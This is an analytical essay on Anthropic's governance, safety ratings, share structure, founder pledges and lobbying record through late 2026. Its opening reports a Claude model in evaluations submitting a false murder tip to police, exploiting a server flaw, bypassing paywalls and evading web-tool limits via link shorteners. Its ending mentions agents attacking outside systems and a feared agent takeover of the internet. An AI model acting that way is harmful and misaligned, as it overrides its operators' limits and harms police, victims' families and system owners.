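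On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It had no such information, and the tip ended up marked as spam.

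Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families," the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

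Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered this kind of behavior and three others. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It did not name the organizations, saying that some had asked it not to and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

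Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier attacks. That seems fair for a tip that nobody acted on, but the delay is more worrying. Nobody noticed for weeks that a model had contacted the police about a murder, which suggests that a more harmful action could also have gone unnoticed. In August Anthropic had admitted that its spring security work overlooked evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

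### Candor or advertising

Supporters of Anthropic see these disclosures as candor that hurts the company. Skeptics suspect that it is advertising how powerful its models are, or admitting to problems before someone else exposes them. City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the British politician Darren Jones has mentioned claims that the wider alarm about AI is "marketing hype" ahead of share sales.

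Advertising explains some disclosures better than others. Disclosing that a model breaks into computers also shows customers that it is capable. But a company choosing software to handle its email has little reason to want a model that blackmails executives, and a small model sending nonsense to the police would impress nobody.

Fear of exposure is a more plausible selfish motive. Suppose a scandal does five times as much damage when outsiders uncover it as when the company announces it. A company that cares only about its reputation should then announce anything with more than a 20 percent chance of coming out. The attacks on real computers probably met that condition, because their victims might have traced them and METR was about to read many of the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute had also reported an incident with Mythos 5 from its own testing on August 4.

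The false tip was less likely than the hacking to become public, because the police had no obvious way to connect a message in their spam to Anthropic. An employee could still have leaked the story, but telling the police is better evidence of candor than disclosing the hacking. Anthropic was also weeks away from publishing its prospectus, which gave it a legal reason to avoid concealing problems but made bad publicity more expensive.

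Anthropic has been less open about giving outsiders early access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that the AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A company that reports its own failures still chooses what to look for and how to describe it. Testers with early access can find problems that the company missed or would rather not discuss, so withholding a model from them counts against the claim that Anthropic puts openness first.

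### How outsiders grade Anthropic

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

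| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |

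Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also came first, with a C+, in the previous edition.

The institute wants AI development to slow down, and its choice of indicators reflects that. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized in October 2025. This may have lowered every company's grade, but it makes a bias in Anthropic's favor unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the graders had to assume companies' official reports were true. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company that documents its practices well can do better in the other areas too. Anthropic's lead may therefore partly reflect how much it publishes.

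Anthropic has no lead over OpenAI in existential safety, the area most relevant to its founders' stated purpose. Both companies got a D+ for their plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. If that area counted for half of the total, Anthropic's letter grades would average about 2.05 (a C) on a scale where an A is 4, and OpenAI's would average 1.78 (a C-).

The panel called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate" and objected that "detection is not prevention." It urged Anthropic to work on prevention as seriously as on detection and to restore its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasized that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments.

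Other ratings are narrower. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index can help a business choose a model, but a model could score well even if its developer had poor security or would never delay a release.

Anthropic's first place in the institute's ranking is useful to a customer choosing among these companies. A government deciding whether to let any of them build superintelligence needs to know whether the most careful one is careful enough, and Anthropic's D+ in existential safety suggests that it is not.

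## Who can hold the company to its purpose

Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy at any time, so people who want more than its leaders' word look to its legal structure. Founders who give someone else the power to overrule them make it harder to abandon the company's purpose later. They give up far more by doing this if they expect to drop the purpose than if they expect to keep to it.

Suppose a company's founders could one day gain $10 billion by abandoning its purpose, and an unbreakable promise to keep to it would bring them staff and goodwill worth $3 billion now. Sincere founders, who see a 10 percent chance of ever wanting to break the promise, expect it to cost them $1 billion, so they make it. Insincere founders, who put the chance at 80 percent, expect it to cost $8 billion, so they refuse. But if founders could escape the promise three times out of four, the insincere ones would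 expect it to cost only $2 billion, and they would make it too, as long as outsiders did not notice how easy it was to escape.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, uses the common image of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. According to a longtime critic, employees said more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound Anthropic in this way. Unlike Ulysses, however, Anthropic could release itself from the commitment.

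### What the law requires of the directors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects, but Delaware law gives few people the right to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by an unsafe model might sue Anthropic for negligence, but not for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not sue, because the trust's one share carries no economic rights.

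Winning a lawsuit against the directors would be even harder. If they were well informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors would almost certainly meet that standard whether they released a model after months of testing or held it back.

The form therefore protects directors who want to put the purpose first, but it does little to compel those who don't. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the protection with Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation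 could have weighed the public's interest too.

Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil," in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's purpose has more legal force because it is in the charter, where directors can rely on it if investors sue. But Google's founders kept voting control through a special class of shares, so outside investors could not have forced them to abandon the motto. If the critics are right, founder control did not keep Google to its motto.

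Other listed benefit corporations provide little guidance. ABC News named the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Warby Parker, for example, rarely has to choose between profit and global safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic to come when the public benefit "becomes costly."

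### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes and money among five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the vote between them | Yes |
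| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the October filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

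The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, so they would depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Since April, Anthropic's policy has let them request outside reviews, but the company can amend it.

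The founders' single share gives them a majority on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the share's voting power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Their control ends only after five of the seven have left the founders' company and stayed out for 90 days, which could take decades.

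Once founder control ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the board quickly. The trust's share does not expire, so it should matter more after the founders leave, when nobody else will hold a guaranteed majority of the general vote.

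The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes a plan to give the founders extra votes, which they had not had before. People familiar with the plan said it would help insulate the leaders from outside shareholders. Founders would have good reason to want such protection whether they feared that investors would demand reckless releases or simply wanted to stay in charge.

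Anthropic could have given the 50.1 percent to the trust, which would have kept investors from taking control just as well and made the founders answerable to someone. Its prospectus justified the choice by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Sincere founders could easily believe that, since they know far more about AI than the trustees do. But founders should bind themselves partly because they may be wrong about themselves, and giving them this share does not guard against that.

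### How the trust can lose its powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's own lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats. The lawyers presented this as a failsafe, and it has a sensible purpose, since trustees who answer to nobody could also make terrible decisions.

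However, Anthropic did not reveal the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders might not need to use such a power, because the threat of losing authority could keep the trustees from acting against stockholders. It suggested that Anthropic was withholding the terms because people would dislike them. On October 7, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) objected that the trust agreement was still not public. A voting agreement that might oblige the trust to appoint certain directors was not public either. A company trying to prove its commitment would normally want outsiders to see how strong that commitment is.

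In a paper covered in June by Fortune (2026), Fried compared Anthropic with OpenAI and with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Fried considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, though not because it had solved the conflict between mission and profit. The main difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Investors may be more willing to fund a company if they have this power, but it also makes the trust weaker evidence of commitment.

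The listing changed who can end the trust. All seven founders must now agree, along with a majority of shareholders who have voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the founders' 50.1 percent counts toward that majority, the shareholder vote adds no further check. But Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees," which suggests a stronger check and would explain why Anthropic gave employees a class of stock that votes only on specified protections.

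Outside investors cannot remove the trust against the founders' wishes, so it is much safer from them than it was. It has less protection from the founders, although any one of them can block its dissolution. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven would agree to dissolve it would be about 48 percent. Their choices would not be independent, because they have worked together for years and two of them are siblings. Requiring unanimity is more likely to stop one ambitious founder than a group that has persuaded itself to dissolve the trust.

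### A profitable model the trustees think unsafe

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model they expect to earn $10 billion a year, and the trustees think it could help someone cause a catastrophe. The trustees cannot forbid the release. Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise the company and ask for an outside review, but otherwise they must act through the directors they elect.

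It is also unclear whether the board would get to decide. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a release. But Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, so a majority of directors could order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignored it. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three if they all agreed with the trustees.

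In early October the trust had only three directors on the board, because one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor's representative. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have approved the release himself if the vote had split 3 to 3. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, and leaving it empty for months suggests they did not expect a fight.

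The trust's directors might also side with the executives. They must use their own judgment about what is best for the company and its public benefit, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. Two of these directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees could replace directors who disagreed, but that would take time. If the executives had released the model's weights for anyone to download by then, the new board could not get them back, though it could still shut down a model that customers reached through Anthropic's own computers.

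If the board did order a delay, the founders could not reverse it with their 50.1 percent, because shareholders do not make such decisions and only the trust can remove its directors. They would have to dissolve the trust, which would require all seven to agree and enough others to support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute like this one, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." A listed company usually needs weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, so the trustees could at least gain some time for further testing.

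The employees might not support the trustees. By NPR's figures, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, or $44 million each on average, though early employees hold far more than recent ones. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. Many joined because they feared reckless development, and some would probably support the trustees anyway. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), from the Harvard Law Review, warned that Anthropic and OpenAI had reduced the influence of ordinary shareholders but left their missions exposed to others who want profit, such as the big technology companies that supply them and employees with equity.

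OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it gave in when employees and investors revolted. Most of the directors who had voted against him soon lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure if Amodei and much of the staff threatened to leave.

OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee a more direct power to stop a release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its chair does not sit on the commercial company's board. But many of the foundation's other directors do, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's authority is still clearer than the trust's,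 and OpenAI promised it to a public official who has reason to check that the company complies.

Anthropic's structure works much better when investors demand an unsafe release. The founders and the trust together choose every director and control the general vote, so they can delay the release if they agree to. Investors could sell their shares or sue, but Delaware courts would probably defer to the directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" before releasing models and not to bend to business pressure. The structure gives him the power to keep that promise, but others could not easily use it to enforce the promise against him.

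### What specialists and investors object to

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge he does not have "strong hopes" for the trust after the listing, because trustees make no daily decisions. A former Anthropic employee doubted that the trust had any meaningful power. Those judgments are too harsh if they mean that the trust could never stop a release, since a board majority can dismiss the chief executive. They are more convincing about ordinary decisions, because a company can become less safe through hundreds of small choices about testing and deadlines, none of which would justify a boardroom fight.

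Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the trust and the founders together hold the real governing power, and that people must decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. She thinks the main constraint on any good intentions will be that Anthropic "needs money." Anthropic has enough cash that no lender or investor could dictate its decisions right away. But it has promised to buy far more computing power than that cash would pay for, and a low share price would make it harder to raise the rest.

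Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target." The delay Anthropic announced in November did not test this, because management chose it.

Many investors dislike the arrangement for a different reason. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote." Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. On November 10, SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on corporate governance, published a letter urging caution about the offering. It had already urged Morgan Stanley, an underwriter, to postpone the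 offering.

Shareholders at other technology companies have accepted similar terms. According to figures Lichtenberg took from finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may therefore have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected founder control to increase their returns, not because they accepted a sacrifice for safety.

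Investors who want a vote and critics who want stronger safeguards both complain that the founders answer to too few people, but they want opposite remedies. Giving ordinary shareholders more power would make it easier to discipline Anthropic for wasting money, but harder for the company to run at a loss for safety. A trust with more power, published terms and its own expert staff would address the critics' complaint without making it harder for the company to accept such losses.

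### The founders' money

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The seven pledges total roughly $112 billion.

Courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise to give to charity, particularly if no charity has relied on it. If a pledge names no recipient, nobody has an obvious right to sue. The founders' pledge resembles one by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, who promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. The founders could remove doubt about their own pledge by moving the shares irrevocably into charitable funds, though they would then have to explain any control they kept over how the funds spent the money. Until they do something like that, the main penalty for breaking the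 pledge is disgrace.

Anthropic promised at least 5 percent of its stock to public benefit and has already put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into what it calls its Public Benefit Fund. The transfer is stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise alone. But the fund is Anthropic's own, and its Class N shares carry no votes, so the gift costs all the shareholders money but doesn't reduce the founders' control.

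The founders' pledges make simple greed a less likely explanation of their conduct. If the fund's shares are 5 percent of the company, there are about 17 billion shares in total, and each founder owns 1.4 percent of the company. A decision that raised Anthropic's value by $100 billion would make each founder $1.4 billion richer before donations and about $280 million richer after them. That is still a large incentive, but someone who mainly wanted to be rich would not have promised to give away the other $1.1 billion.

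The pledges could also give the founders an unselfish reason to keep the share price high. If they expect their donations to save lives, a costly delay would leave less money for the people they hope to help. The founders would then feel commercial pressure as a moral obligation, which might be harder to resist than a desire for personal wealth.

The pledges do not rebut the charge that the founders want power, which is closer to Ben Thompson's worry about Anthropic. The founders together own about 10 percent of the company. If they gave away 80 percent of that stake, they would own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away as much as 98 percent and still have a say in how the controlling share of votes is cast. The founders would also gain influence by choosing where $112 billion in donations goes.

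The founders let trustees choose most of the board, and no founder can use the controlling share alone. People who wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to accept either limit, unless they needed both to reassure staff and investors. The founders seem to trust themselves with AI more than they trust investors or the trustees. Kreps described "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really believe their work is for humanity's good. Founders who believe that could give up most of their money and still see no reason to give up control.

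## Lobbying: public interest or self-interest

A law could restrain Anthropic's founders in ways that its trustees cannot. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that Congress should require testing and audits of AI models during training, and require the models to meet set standards before release. Since then, opponents of regulation have accused Anthropic of seeking strict rules to hurt its competitors, while some AI safety campaigners have accused it of weakening the rules they proposed.

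*Regulatory capture* means shaping rules so that they serve the regulated company, for example by burdening its competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get governments to design it for their benefit. A safety law that cost every AI developer $20 million a year would consume half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million, but would equal only 0.06 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

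A company that wanted the law for commercial reasons would want it to cover small developers too. It would favor rules it already follows and its rivals do not, and resist rules it would struggle to meet. A company that sincerely wanted regulation would accept some rules that burden it more than its rivals. It might still oppose a demanding rule it thought would backfire, so its reasons and counterproposals matter too.

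### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly all startups. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan. The original version would have let the state sue a company for inadequate precautions even if nobody had been hurt.

Anthropic wrote to the legislature that July, offering to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes." Under its proposal, the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, and a court would then consider how good the company's safety plan had been. Anthropic also opposed a new state agency with power to set standards, arguing that the field had no established best practices and that the agency would lack experience building frontier models.

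The letter also asked lawmakers to narrow whistleblower protections and delete a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model. That rule would have had little effect on Anthropic but a considerable one on Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier.

In August, by one critic's count, lawmakers fully granted five of Anthropic's requests, partly granted three and rejected one. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

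The change to enforcement mattered most. Anthropic was worth about $18 billion in early 2024. If one of its models had caused $500 billion of damage, lawsuits that took everything the company had could have recovered less than 4 percent of that. The threat of being sued afterward therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent the largest catastrophes, which Anthropic's founders said they feared most.

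The same critic says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and softened its opposition only because its staff objected. He adds that the company never formally supported the final version, because its last letter lacked the word "support" in the subject line, where California officials look for it.

Amodei gave a different account on December 7, 2026, in a reply to another critic on X. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation. He said Anthropic had concluded early that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and all of them hated it. By his account, he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternatives and trying to get the industry to soften its opposition. When other companies still found the amended version too strict, Anthropic refused to concede more, and he phoned the governor to repeat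 its cautious support. He also said an investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

Amodei's letter to Newsom is evidence of good intentions, because a company that only wanted a weaker bill would probably have stayed silent after winning its amendments. Anthropic's hard work on the bill is not, since a lobbyist who wants to weaken a bill also works hard. But the amendments made the bill easier on every large developer, including Anthropic, which fits the charge of weakening safety rules much better than the charge of regulatory capture.

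### Transparency laws in the states

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September. The law imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it puts little burden on startups.

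The bill also required little that Anthropic was not already doing, and lawmakers had dropped a section that would have required outside audits. Amodei said in his December reply that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version earlier, and that lawmakers had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, but the endorsement still had some value, because Anthropic can't repeal a state law the way it can revise its own policy.

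Anthropic was less helpful in New York. In June 2025 Jack Clark, the co-founder who speaks for the company on policy, warned that the state's RAISE Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models, and its supporters called the warning misleading. The episode counts against Anthropic's candor, but it also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants laws that burden startups, because Clark argued against the bill by saying it could hurt them.

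As late as January 2026, Amodei wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This was a retreat from the mandatory testing he had recommended to the Senate. He says Anthropic was asking for what could pass, and that SB 53 let it promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

He also credits the company with a key role in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it gives large developers new duties to report risks from their models, according to WVIK's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Opponents complained that the law harms innovation and "picks winners," Reed reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (2026).

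### The accusation from David Sacks

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of where AI was heading.

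Amodei answered a week later, in October 2025, that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us." He pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53 and said Anthropic preferred one federal standard to many state laws.

The threshold is a strong reply because anyone can check it. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic benefits when startups build products on Claude but not when they train models that could replace it.

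Critics have a better case on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond transparency and called for a federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that limits on open models would push customers toward companies like Anthropic. It quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized Amodei's message to lawmakers as "ban my competition."

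The cost of testing is unlikely to decide who can compete at the frontier. Even if the tests cost $10 million, they would add only 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and a startup that rents someone else's model would not need them. But developers of open models would find it much harder to satisfy a regulator worried about misuse, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Cheap open models from China also threaten Anthropic's profits. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason and a commercial reason to favor the same rule, so its support is weak evidence of which matters more to it.

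### Federal pre-emption and political money

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed using *pre-emption*, the power of Congress to override state laws, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times that June, when many in the industry supported it. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei also wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome," a standard that would have excluded the audits he had once wanted.

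A longtime critic reported, without naming a source, that Clark had privately urged a Republican congressman in December 2024 to override state AI laws. The report is consistent with Anthropic's public preference for a single federal standard. But if true, it would mean that the company was less protective of state laws in private than the fight over the ban suggested.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. The group was set up to counter Leading the Future, which had raised more than $100 million, mostly from investors and executives who wanted lighter rules. The donation equaled less than 0.07 percent of the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors that month. Anthropic could use the influence it gained for any purpose, so the donation is weaker evidence of its motives than its positions on particular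 bills.

### The leaked federal bill

The most damaging evidence is a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, which Politico published in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) added that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

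Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

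Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have given no special weight to the department's judgment. The court would also have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

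Hashim thought the draft's rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. But the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules as AI advanced.

Gold wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that Anthropic, long seen as the frontier lab that promoted safety, was on the defensive. Within days, the company promised to revise the bill, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft only put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few offices and left out ideas too new to turn into law.

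Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. He accepted that the bill need not include everything the company wants, but saw the decision to offer such a weak starting point as a very bad sign.

In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes and said the pre-emption language was too broad. He also said he had never read the draft, because it was a quick exercise and not a serious attempt to pass a bill. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told Politico in October, when it called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

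He still defended the role of courts, arguing that an agency becomes more rigorous when it must justify its decisions to a judge. He said an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a disciplined process and may approve too much. Anthropic also had a new reason to want legal limits, since the government had forced Fable off the market that June without publishing its reasons. But his argument supports only the right to a hearing. It does not explain why the judge should consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of allowing it.

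Amodei now promises to support stronger rules, and the differences are large:

| Issue | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's position, November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Power to block | A court order, for a few imminent risks | Government may block releases and internal training that pose unacceptable risk, under a defined process |
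| State laws | Overridden for frontier AI | Federal rules mainly a minimum, so states can go further |

### How both accusations can be true

Suppose safety rules are graded by strictness from 0 to 10, and Anthropic already operates at level 5 and its rivals at level 3. A law at level 5 would cost the rivals money and Anthropic almost nothing, while a law at level 8 would be expensive for all of them. A company that cared only about profit would try to move a proposed law to level 5, whether it started at level 3 or level 8. Sacks would be right that the company was promoting regulation that hurts competitors, and safety campaigners would be right that it was weakening their bills.

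A sincere company would do the same if it believed a level 5 law was the strictest that could pass. Amodei says this is what happened with SB 1047 and SB 53. Those two bills are therefore weaker evidence of motive than either group of critics supposes.

A company lobbying in the public interest and one lobbying for itself should behave differently once a stricter law becomes possible. By October 2026, the FRONTIER Act had sponsors in Congress, and AI incidents over the summer had made safety more popular. Anthropic's draft was still weaker on the points that would have constrained it most. Hashim blamed business interests and quoted Mowshowitz's view that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about weak enforcement against everyone. That fear is understandable after the disputes over Fable and the Pentagon, but it is still self-interested.

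Anthropic's later proposals count in its favor, but less than if it had included them in its draft, because it published them after a backlash. Public anger does not explain everything that followed, however, since Amodei had called for outside evaluators and a slower industry in September, before the leak.

### Proposals to slow the industry

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei adopted the phrase in September because, he said, AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

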